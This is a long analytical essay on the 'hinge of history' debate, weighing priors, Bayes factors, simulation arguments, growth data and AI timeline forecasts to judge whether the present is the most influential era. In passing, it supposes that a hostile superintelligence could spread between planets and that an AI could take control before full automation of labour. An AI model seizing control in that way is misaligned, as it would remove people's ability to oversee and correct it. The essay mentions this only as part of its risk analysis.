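MacAskill suggested using this failure by putting a prior over the two Beta parameters instead of fixing them at 1 or 1/2. The 2,000 quiet centuries would then count heavily against both of Ord's choices and in favour of parameters that make lock-in rare. Ord liked the suggestion and conceded that it might weaken or remove the effect of mixing his prior with MacAskill's. That depends on whether we mix the priors before or after taking the quiet centuries into account.

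Suppose we give half the weight to Laplace's rule and half to a constant risk of one in a million per century. If we update each prior separately on the 2,000 quiet centuries and then mix them equally, the chance for this century is about 1 in 4,000. If we mix them first and then update, the chance drops to about 1 in 800,000, because Laplace's rule made so many quiet centuries very improbable and therefore loses almost all its weight. Bayes' rule requires the second procedure if the weights express our confidence before we look at history.

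This looks like a serious problem for Ord, but his parameter h partly answers it. If we count lives and start with a 50% chance of a decisive event within the first 100 billion, roughly the number lived so far, then there was also a 50% chance of seeing none by now. The chance of one during the next five billion lives is then 5/205, or 2.4%, which is only about half of Ord's 5%.

Setting h to 100 billion just because it fits would be suspicious. Someone with no idea where to set h could instead give equal probability to every order of magnitude from one life to 10^24 lives. The first 100 billion lives make the small values very unlikely, and the chance for the next five billion is about 1 in 600. On these assumptions, the past lowers Ord's estimate considerably, but not to anything like one in a million.

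One commenter thought that history also counts against the uniform prior. If we treat a prior as a hypothesis about how important events are spread over time, a uniform one would have made it extremely unlikely that humanity's first million years would include the first trip to the Moon, or that the first 10,000 years of agriculture would lead to the modern world. Another commenter replied that priors like Ord's would have made it just as surprising that these things took so long. This commenter also distinguished the first time something happens from the time when it is most common. For example, the first year in which somebody is called Steve probably comes early, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time.

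Michael Dickens, another participant, argued that new things must happen more often in early centuries, because fewer and fewer are left to do. If an important development is what makes a century the most influential, that century is probably the one in which the development first happens, since repeats will matter less. MacAskill wasn't persuaded by the list of past events. He replied that going to the Moon counts as evidence only if it was important compared with what is still to come, which was the question at issue. But he agreed that earlier generations should get more weight, and didn't think it mattered much whether the extra weight went into the prior or came from later evidence.

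### Short futures again

Ord's prior is closely related to the astrophysicist Richard Gott's version of the doomsday argument, which says that for any x, there is an x% chance that we are among the first x% of all people who will ever live. On this view, there is a 50% chance that at least as many people will follow us as have already lived, and a one in a million chance that we are in the first millionth of all people.

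An anonymous commenter objected that this makes great influence likely only if the future is short. If 10^24 people will live, Gott's reasoning gives a chance of only 1 in 10^13 that we are among the first 10^11. The problem remains if the decisive event is a benevolent lock-in followed by a vast population, which Ord's 5% could include. Almost everybody in that history would live after the event, so under the self-sampling assumption it would be an enormous coincidence for us to live before it. Shlegeris favours a short future or a simulation as the explanation, but the commenter also allowed for extreme luck and for the possibility that early people don't have unusual influence.

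Ord said he wasn't assuming that we live extremely early, and answered the objection about long futures with a calculation. Gott's rule implies a probability of 1/k that the total number of people who ever live will be at least k times the number so far. A future ten times as large is a tenth as likely, so each order of magnitude adds the same amount to the expected total. Because there are infinitely many orders of magnitude, the expected number of future people is infinite, even though the median is only about 100 billion.

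Ord warned that this result may be brittle. If we were certain that the total number of people would not exceed 10^100, for instance, the expected total would be about 206 times the number so far, or roughly 20 trillion. The commenter compared the argument to the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble has an infinite expected payoff because the prize doubles each time its probability halves. If the prize grows by a factor of 1.99 instead of 2, the expected payoff is only 199.

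The reply also doesn't answer the original objection, as Ord partly recognised when he said that it addressed a slightly different claim. An infinite expected population may be a good reason to work on preventing extinction, but it doesn't raise the probability both that we are highly influential and that a vast future lies ahead. The commenter added that Gott's rule gives the probability of our position for a given total population, so we still need a separate prior for the total.

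A diminishing prior changes how much we should doubt evidence of present danger. In the comments on Shlegeris's *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (2020), one participant argued that anyone who assumes a long future is possible has to doubt such evidence to some extent. The doubt has to be extreme under a uniform prior but can be much milder under a diminishing one. Another participant couldn't see why the prior should diminish at all, because people in later times will know more and so may be more influential.

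### Other ways to weight early times

One commenter proposed averaging over many simple accounts of how influence might vary as a compromise, with more weight on simpler accounts. Influence could stay level, rise steadily, fall steadily, or have a single peak or trough. Assuming a large future, the commenter began with a 20% chance that the most influential moment was in the past and a 1% chance that it falls in the next ten centuries. The commenter then raised these figures to more than 50% and 2%, because causes come before effects, which favours early times. If we leave out the past, which a donor can ignore, the next ten centuries have more than a 4% chance of containing the most influential moment still to come.

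Ord was sympathetic but questioned whether a uniform prior with an arbitrary end point is the simplest option, since he thought an exponential distribution was at least as simple. He also doubted that an account in which influence rises steadily would put much probability on any particular late date. Influence would peak at the end of history, and because nobody knows when that is, the probability would be spread over a very long time.

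Another commenter reached an exponential prior by a different argument. Someone who wakes up with no knowledge of the world should give the same chance to the most important time being ten days away, if it is still to come, whether they wake tomorrow or a century later. The exponential is the only continuous distribution with this property, and under it, waiting without result never changes the chance for the next period. That chance depends on the average wait, which the argument doesn't determine. If the average is 20 centuries, the chance for the next century is 4.9%, and if it is 1,000 centuries, the chance is 0.1%. Someone who doesn't know the average has to spread probability over its possible values, and then waiting without result does change the chance for the next century, as it does under Laplace's rule.

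Tobias Baumann, another participant, questioned whether influence is spread evenly over time. If it mostly falls, the most influential generation was probably one of the first, perhaps during a prehistoric population bottleneck. If it mostly rises, the most influential generation will be the last one before lock-in. Either way, it probably isn't ours unless lock-in is close. But if influence is falling, we could easily be more influential than everyone who comes after us. Baumann was agnostic about whether it is falling, but thought the chance was certainly above 1 in 100,000 and arguably above 5%. A donor only needs to compare the present with later times, so this argument is a simple way to get a substantial prior without Laplace's rule.

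A later writer on the EA Forum also looked only at the future, but restarted the count from the present. With n = 0, Laplace's rule gives a 1/2 chance that this century is the most influential of those to come. This discards all the evidence about the risk from the first 2,000 centuries, and the answer depends entirely on the unit of time. If we count in decades, the chance is 1/2 for the next decade and 10/11 for the next ten decades together. Switching to the Jeffreys prior wouldn't help, because it also starts at 1/2.

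In his chapter, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring. He accepts that early people are more likely to be influential, but thinks this conclusion should come from evidence about the world, such as living on a single planet, and not from a fundamental prior. He also finds that it makes little difference that earlier people have more of the future ahead of them, because the first person has only twice as many lives ahead as the person in the middle.

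Pre-emption, the risk that extinction or lock-in comes first, could make a much bigger difference, but the chapter treats it separately from influence. MacAskill's model for the timing of donations includes it in the discount rate. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* finds this odd, since the rest of the chapter hardly uses the model. The complaint seems fair. A donor who saves money for a later century loses if lock-in comes before then, whichever part of the model contains that risk. The risk can be treated separately as long as the final decision counts it exactly once.

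### Measuring history by technological progress

Shulman suggested spreading the chance of lock-in mostly by level of technology, rather than by years or people. The chance would rise as people get closer to being able to stabilise a civilisation permanently, and fall afterwards because lock-in may already have happened. If the chance stayed at 1 in 1,000 per year, the world would almost certainly be in a permanent state within a million years, leaving later people unable to change it.

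The choice between these clocks was central to a public argument in 2024. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, asked how likely it is that anyone's life overlaps with the most important period in history. He supposed that humanity will last 300,000 years and that a long life lasts 100, which is 0.033% of the total, though he wrote 0.33%. He knew that about 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, but didn't think this made much difference. He also argued that progress had slowed since about 1970, and that the iPhone matters far less than electricity, sanitation or the germ theory of disease.

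The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024) with an argument loosely based on Ord's. He argued that the 0.03% figure is right for events equally likely in any year, such as the largest asteroid strike in human history. For events equally likely to involve any person, such as the birth of the greatest playwright, the figure is 7%, or about 10% if we include everyone alive at some point during one long lifetime. New weapons and inventions depend on technological progress, so Alexander tried to estimate how much of it has happened since deBoer was born.

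World output has grown from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year in deBoer's lifetime, which is two-thirds of its total absolute increase. Alexander preferred to count proportional growth, using logarithms, because going from 10 bushels of corn to 100 matters more than going from 10,000 to 10,100. By that measure, about 20% of the growth in output and about 15% of the growth in productivity came in deBoer's lifetime. He settled on a 15% prior that the most exciting technological advance so far came in that lifetime. He then doubled this to get about 30% for another change as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions within a lifetime, because there have been two such changes so far.

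This estimate also depends on the starting date. If a threefold increase is a fifth of all proportional growth, total growth must be 3^5, or 243-fold. The starting economy would then be about $500 billion a year, roughly the size of the world economy a few centuries ago. Starting instead from a few million hunter-gatherers with a combined output of perhaps $3 billion a year would reduce the 20% to about 10%. The doubling also slightly overstates the result. If such changes come at random and we expect 0.3 of them in a lifetime, the chance of at least one is 26% rather than 30%.

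Neither correction brings the figure close to 0.03%. But Alexander's 30% is a prior for an economic transformation, and the two earlier transformations didn't determine the rest of history. He tentatively suggested 7% for an apocalypse in our lifetime, but admitted he didn't know how to do the calculation. The 7% is the share of all people born so far who would be alive to see the end if it came tomorrow, which is different from the chance that it comes soon.

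DeBoer replied in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* that we are by definition more likely to live in ordinary times than extraordinary ones, and that people naturally exaggerate the importance of their own era. He added that, by Alexander's reasoning, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much cause to think their times were extraordinary. They did have cause, and they were right about technology. But anyone in the 1860s who concluded that the whole future would be settled in their lifetime was wrong, and measuring time by technological progress would have done little to reveal the mistake.

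## How far general evidence can move the prior

A tiny prior isn't enough to reject the claim that we live at the most influential time in history, because ordinary observations often overturn tiny priors. MacAskill gives the example of a shuffled pack of cards. Any particular order has a prior of 1 in 52!, or about 1 in 10^68, yet someone who deals the pack face up can be almost certain of its order. Anyone arguing against the claim therefore also has to show that the evidence for it is weak.

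### The comparison with a clinical trial

Raising the probability of a claim from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10,000. Starting from 1 in 100 million, it takes a factor of about 10 million. By comparison, MacAskill notes that a randomised controlled trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, has a Bayes factor of around 3 under reasonable assumptions. The statistician Harold Jeffreys called a factor of 100 "decisive".

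MacAskill doubts that the arguments for value lock-in or the time of perils should count for much more than one such trial. They are informal arguments about future events and don't rest on data. Most neither extrapolate a trend nor describe a well-understood physical mechanism, and few outside critics have examined them closely. To raise the probability of the hinge claim from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, they would need to be about three million times as strong as the evidence from the trial.

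Several modest pieces of evidence can together overcome a very low prior, because Bayes factors multiply when the evidence is independent. Nine pieces with a factor of 3 each would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to above 1 in 10, and fifteen would do the same for a prior of 1 in 100 million. But the arguments that we live at the most influential time aren't independent. If people tend to exaggerate the dangers of new technology, that mistake could affect most of the arguments at once.

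The strength of evidence needed also depends on the prior. Raising the probability that we live at the most influential time to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about 8,600 from Mogensen's prior of about 1 in 77,000, compared with about 10^17 from MacAskill's lowest prior of 1 in 10^18.

### Counting false alarms

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill reached a similar conclusion by asking how often people would have had evidence like ours and been wrong. If this is the most influential time, we would surely have some apparent evidence of it, so the probability of that evidence is about 1. He put the probability of such evidence in an ordinary century at 0.01, which would be about right if people in only one of the past 100 centuries had good reason to think theirs was the most influential time. The Bayes factor is then 1/0.01, or 100, which moves a prior of 1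 in 100,000 to a posterior of 1 in 1,000.

MacAskill considered 0.01 conservative. People could have argued that their own times were the most influential during the early years of Christianity or Islam, the Reformation, the industrial revolution or the world wars. If ten of the last hundred centuries offered evidence as good as ours, the factor drops to 10 and the posterior to 1 in 10,000. His 2020 paper adds the example of Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin unified China, but the dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

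One commenter gave examples of the opposite mistake. The Roman poet Lucretius and Isaac Newton both noticed how many inventions were recent, but concluded that humanity was young or had been set back by disasters, rather than that progress was speeding up. Another commenter, who had no supporting figures, suspected that for most of history people thought of their times as stagnant or cyclical.

MacAskill replied that such cases wouldn't give him a high posterior. He is right that if people at a hinge often fail to notice it, the evidence is less likely under the hinge claim and the factor falls below 100. But if people rarely think their own times are special, false alarms must also be rare, which raises the factor. Nobody in the discussion had counted missed hinges or false alarms.

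With a record of a hundred centuries, this method can't support a factor much above 100, however good the evidence is. Even if none of those centuries had produced a false alarm, Laplace's rule would put the chance of one in the next century at 1 in 102. The method also lumps together very different kinds of evidence. A preacher during the Reformation and an economist today might both think they live at a decisive time, but only the economist can point to a world economy that grows by about 3% a year. The relevant rate is how often ordinary centuries produce evidence of that particular kind.

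### Mistaken reasoning as a third hypothesis

MacAskill argues that the hinge claim is "fishy" as well as unlikely. If you deal a pack of cards and they come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs, then the two to the ace of diamonds, and so on, you should doubt that anyone shuffled the pack. A shuffle is as likely to produce this order as any other, but an unshuffled pack could easily produce it. A random-looking order gives you no such reason for doubt.

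Similarly, if your reasoning tells you that you live in the most influential century ever, you should suspect a mistake. You wouldn't have the same reason for suspicion if it told you that you live in the 1,047th most influential. Let E be the fact that this seems to be the hinge, and M the possibility that a convincing mistake has made it seem so. If H and M are the only explanations,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(M) × P(E | M)]

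When the prior probability of a mistake, P(M), is much larger than that of a real hinge, P(H), a mistake remains the better explanation even if the evidence is exactly what we would expect at a real hinge.

MacAskill gives several reasons to think P(M) is large. Current events are easier to appreciate than future events involving technologies nobody has invented. People who want the world to take extinction more seriously have a motive to overstate the risk. People have also overestimated the dangers of trains, bicycles and many modern drugs, though he admits these are anecdotes and would like to see a proper study.

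This is a good reason for caution, but the 0.01 for false alarms already allows for it, because a convincing mistake is one way the evidence could appear if the hinge claim were false. Someone who calculates a posterior of 1 in 1,000 and then lowers it again because the claim is fishy has counted the same doubt twice.

One commenter pointed out that, by this reasoning, even people who really did live at the hinge of history shouldn't believe it. MacAskill replied that he could imagine evidence that would make him confident he was living at the hinge, at least setting aside the possibility that we live in a simulation.

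### The simulation example

The present may also seem so important because we are in a simulation. If later civilisations run detailed computer simulations of the past, they may be most interested in its turning points, much as historians today pay more attention to the industrial revolution than to fourth-century Indonesia. MacAskill therefore argued that apparent evidence that we live at the most influential time shouldn't greatly raise the probability that we live at that time and are *not* in a simulation. He was reluctant to put much weight on this argument, and thought it more likely that the arguments for living at the most influential time are weak.

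A commenter worked through an example with three explanations. The priors are 0.001 for the hinge claim, 0.1 for a simulation and 0.01 for a convincing error. If any of them is true, the present is certain to seem like the hinge. The priors add up to 0.111, and dividing each by that total gives posteriors of 0.9% for the hinge claim, 90% for a simulation and 9% for an error. All three explanations become nine times as probable, and their order doesn't change.

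The table shows how the result responds to other assumptions, as an illustration.

| Assumptions | Hinge | Simulation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the comment | 0.9% | 90% | 9% |
| Only 1% of simulated people seem to be at the hinge | 8.3% | 8.3% | 83% |
| No chance of a simulation | 9.1% | 0% | 91% |
| No chance of a simulation, and a prior of 0.001 for error | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Prior of 0.05 for the hinge | 31% | 63% | 6% |

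The 90% depends mainly on the prior probability that we are in a simulation and on the assumption that all simulated people seem to be at the hinge. One participant, a software engineer, thought the prior was extraordinarily low. Another warned against counting the same argument twice, because much of the usual case that we are simulated already relies on the claim that early humans would be unusually interesting to simulate.

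Even a high probability of being simulated might not change what an altruist should do. Shulman gave a hypothetical example in which people at the real hinge can influence 10^60 future people, and later civilisations simulate their lives 10^50 times. People at an ordinary time can influence 10^55 future people and are simulated 10^42 times. Nearly everyone who seems to be at the hinge is then in a simulation, but most of the value still depends on what the real people do. Someone choosing a policy for all of these people, real and simulated, should therefore give priority to the hinge. Shulman allowed that this conclusion might change if most of the value in history lay inside simulations.

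### What our place in history adds

MacAskill treats some general evidence as strong. His 2019 post lists several unusual features of the present, including rapid growth and the fact that everyone lives on one planet. In a footnote, he put his posterior for the hinge claim at 0.1% to 1%, but said this range felt "very made-up and very unstable". If the prior is 1 in 100,000, the range implies a Bayes factor of roughly 100 to 1,000, so he was giving these features at least as much weight as Jeffreys's "decisive" evidence. The 2020 paper gives no posterior, which *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* calls a shame.

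MacAskill thinks three features of the present should cause a "major update" towards the hinge claim. Everyone lives on one planet, so a single disaster can kill everyone. The population and the economy are tiny compared with those of an interstellar civilisation, so any given sum of money is a larger share of the total. And people can communicate almost instantly, whereas a message to the nearest star takes four years.

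MacAskill considers rapid growth the strongest argument. If the world economy grew by even 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth near the present rate can therefore last for only a short part of a long history. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, they are more likely to discover one while technology is advancing quickly. MacAskill says that anyone who thinks there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually high growth should think there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years.

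This implies a much larger Bayes factor than the comparison with a trial suggests. Suppose that history lasts for a billion years, or 10 million centuries, that rapid growth lasts for 100 of them, and that the most influential century has a 10% chance of falling in that period. A randomly chosen century has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so. The Bayes factor is therefore 10,000, which raises the prior from 1 in 10 million to a posterior of 1 in 1,000. This is the 10% divided equally among the 100 centuries. If the most influential century were certain to fall in the growth period, the posterior would be 1 in 100. These two posteriors happen to match the ends of MacAskill's 2019 range.

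Assuming a longer history doesn't change the final probability that we live at the most influential time. If history lasts a thousand times as long, the prior is a thousand times lower, but finding ourselves in the growth period by chance is also a thousand times less likely, so the two effects cancel out. An astronomically long future is therefore much less of a problem for the claim than the low prior suggests. The number of centuries that share the unusual features of ours matters more.

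MacAskill's main reservation about treating our life on one planet as evidence of unusual influence is that many future people may also live close together. Growth could slow and leave people mostly on Earth for tens of thousands of years. Even after they begin to settle the solar system, light needs only about an hour to cross the asteroid belt, so one group could still influence everyone else. Settling other planets may also do little for safety, because the annual risk of an asteroid collision is only about 1 in 100 million and a hostile superintelligence could probably reach a second planet. Rapid change also makes long-term projects harder to plan, which could reduce the influence of altruists who care about the distant future.

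If the comparison covers only the next 1,000 years, growth and life on a single planet provide little evidence either way, because the nine centuries after this one may well share both. A uniform prior over centuries then stays at roughly 1 in 10. Shulman suggested evidence that does favour the present over later centuries: longtermist altruists now exist but are still very rare. If their numbers grow, crowding will reduce each one's influence. MacAskill thought this was a pretty good argument and acknowledged leaving it off his list.

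### Accelerating growth

Another commenter on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* thought that MacAskill had underrated the evidence from growth, because the growth rate has itself increased. Energy use, the number of people the world can feed and, in modern times, GDP have risen broadly together, by seven or eight factors of ten over human history. The growth rate has risen by three or four factors of ten. If it rises by one more, to about 23% a year, output would grow a billionfold in a single century, more than it has grown in all of history.

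The commenter also considered a more conservative model, in which growth is steady except during occasional revolutions. There have been two, the agricultural revolution about 10,000 years ago and the industrial revolution between 1600 and 1900. Output grew about a hundredfold between them, and each revolution made growth more than ten times faster. Output should grow about tenfold in the next century, so the commenter put the probability of another revolution in that time at "certainly >10%". If revolutions arrive at random, once per hundredfold increase in output on average, the chance of one during a tenfold increase is 39%. But that average comes from a single interval, so 39% is only a rough estimate.

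The historical data on economic growth are poor. David Roodman, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that the human economy has grown faster as it has become larger. If that pattern continued, output would become infinite this century, which is impossible, so the pattern must break at some point. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found very little evidence that growth accelerated steadily from the beginning of agriculture until the twentieth century. One widely used set of estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel thinks the data fit a one-off jump around the industrial revolution at least as well as steady acceleration.

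A detailed reply in the comments accepted that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are unreliable. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population at AD 1 would be enough to distort the estimated growth rates. But the reply argued that a model with separate eras of steady growth still fits the data after 1500 badly, despite having more adjustable parameters. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky's best guess is that accelerating growth is a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the historical record.

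Garfinkel's criticism weakens the 10% estimate less than it weakens Roodman's curve, because the conservative model doesn't depend on smooth acceleration. But the 10% is the probability of faster growth, not of the hinge claim. If, for example, one in ten such growth revolutions led to a lock-in that people alive now were best placed to influence, this would add 1 percentage point to the probability of the hinge claim.

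### Combining priors with Bayes factors

The next table, also illustrative, applies three Bayes factors to two of MacAskill's priors and to Ord's priors from counting centuries and counting lives. The last column gives the Bayes factor needed for a posterior of 10%.

| Prior | Factor of 3 | Factor of 100 | Factor of 10,000 | Needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.000003% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 11 million |
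| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 9.1% | 11,111 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.15% | 4.8% | 83% | 222 |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 84% | 99.8% | 2.1 |

With "decisive" evidence, the posterior ranges from one in a million to 84%, depending on the prior. But the rows shouldn't all use the same factor, partly because they concern different claims. The first is about being among the million most influential people, the second is about the most influential century, and Ord's two priors are for a decisive event this century. Ord's 1 in 20 also already accounts for how few people have lived so far, so using our early position as evidence would count it twice. Much of the support that MacAskill draws from our place in history is therefore unavailable in that row.

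Ord needs little more evidence to move from 5% to 10%, because his odds only have to rise by a factor of 2.1. If a decisive century were certain to produce the evidence, he could reach 10% even if 47% of other centuries would produce equally strong evidence. Someone who starts from 1 in 100,000 could reach 10% only if fewer than about 1 in 11,000 other centuries would produce it.

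## What the forecasts say about transformative AI by 2050

Another growth revolution could have many causes, but the people who expect one soon mostly expect it to come from AI. Few of them forecast transformative AI directly. Most forecast a capability, which they define in different ways:

- High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used this definition and told respondents to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.
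- Full automation of labour, from the same survey, means that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Tom Davidson defines it in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.
- "Minimal AGI" is a term used by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains it as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would add exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories.
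- A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast this and also "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

Minimal AGI matters least for lock-in, because AI with the abilities of a typical office worker could greatly change the economy while leaving people in charge of it. The superhuman researcher is narrower but more important, since it could quickly build AI that outperforms people at everything else. Full automation of labour may come too late to be a useful warning, because it requires machines that can do every physical job, and an AI could take control without them.

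In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes between the time until a capability exists, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The third is the closest to lock-in, but almost all the published probabilities are for the first.

AI could become very capable and still have much smaller effects on the economy than its abilities suggest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days. Even then, the economists forecast that the US economy would grow by only 3.5% a year by 2050. The industrial revolution made growth more than ten times faster, so most of these economists apparently think AI could be this capable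 without causing a transformation on that scale. The paper also found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views about the effects of capable AI, and less from different views about how soon it will arrive.

Other economists expect far more growth. Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour.

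### Forecasts during the original debate

When MacAskill wrote his first post in 2019, the best-known survey of AI researchers dated from 2016. Its combined forecast was a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2061. By 2022, that date had moved only to 2060. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. That implies a chance of just over 50% by 2050.

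The same survey can also support a much lower figure. Researchers gave full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116. A constant chance of about 0.7% per year fits both dates and would give about 18% by 2050. Automation of all tasks and automation of all occupations ought to arrive at about the same time, since an occupation is made up of tasks, and Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap of almost 70 years between the two forecasts.

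The form of the question mattered too. Some respondents gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving, and their combined median was about 2040, 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined median was about 2057, 34 years away. To combine the two sets of answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement calls.

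Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much. She chose this method to avoid relying on intuitions about dates. Her 2020 draft put the median date at around 2050. Her colleague Karnofsky, in *The Most Important Century*, gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A straight line between the first two figures gives about a third by 2050.

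### Laplace's rule applied to AI

Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked what someone should believe if they knew only how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and that they hadn't succeeded. He began with Laplace's rule and counted from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. The rule gives a probability of 65/81, or about 80%, for another 16 years without it, and so about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

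Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule would have told the researchers at Dartmouth that they had a 50% chance of success within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never go that fast. His solution was to choose a lower probability for the first year, based on the record of other ambitious technologies and of well-known mathematical conjectures. If that probability is 1/N, then after n years without success

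P(AGI next year) = 1/(N + n)

Davidson's central choice of N was 300, which gives a chance of 1 in 364 for 2021 and 1 − 363/379, or about 4%, by 2036. This calculation is Ord's adjustment with an even-chance period, h, of 299 years.

Counting only years ignores how quickly the field has grown. Davidson's estimate rose from 4% to 8% when he counted percentage increases in the total research done instead of years, and to 15% when he counted increases in the computation used to train the largest systems. He then averaged these approaches and gave a 10% weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. His final estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives about 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

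Starting with a higher first-year probability of AGI can lead to a lower forecast. In a discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, Davidson considered someone who begins with a 20% weight on AGI being impossible and an 80% weight on Laplace's rule, which gives AGI a 1 in 2 chance in the first year. Under that rule, 64 years without AGI are so surprising that the weight on impossibility rises to more than 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 1.6%. If the first-year probability is 1 in 100 instead, those years are much less surprising and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

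Davidson's method deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems then were far from AGI. Today the omission makes them too low. The method's 11% probability of AGI by 2050 is useful mainly as a prior.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The most dramatic recent change came from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In April 2026, its member Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly. In the November update, every author expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial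 deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

The biggest reason Lifland and colleagues changed their minds was a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their own most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

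They then tried several ways of extrapolating the new trend. The simplest predicted a superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their older model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. These methods aren't independent, because several rely on the same estimate for one company. Mowshowitz thought the update went in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and still nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

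Two founders of Google DeepMind also expect AGI soon. Legg has put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, with full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder. Demis Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). His definition of AGI requires human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

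In a discussion that Patel (2026) introduces in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Whether the median is 2027 or 2030 makes little difference to p. The probability that the remaining obstacles take more than two decades to overcome matters more, but people who forecast the next two years rarely estimate it. The newest survey with a 2050 horizon, by Karger and colleagues in March 2026, asked about AI capabilities only up to 2030. On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance of at least "moderate" progress by then, a scenario in which AI could do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days.

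### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

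Todd made his formal forecasts for the panel that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. The panel began in June 2025, and its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks in the table, FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) and LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), were higher than most but still far too low.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Result |
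|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| $90 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major unsolved mathematics problem around 2054 | AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |

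The last row is the most relevant to p because it comes from a later round of the survey that produced the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence. The researchers were wrong by almost three decades about mathematics, so they could easily be wrong by a decade or two about everything else. Mathematics may be a special case, however, since a computer can check a proof much more easily than a business plan or a surgical technique.

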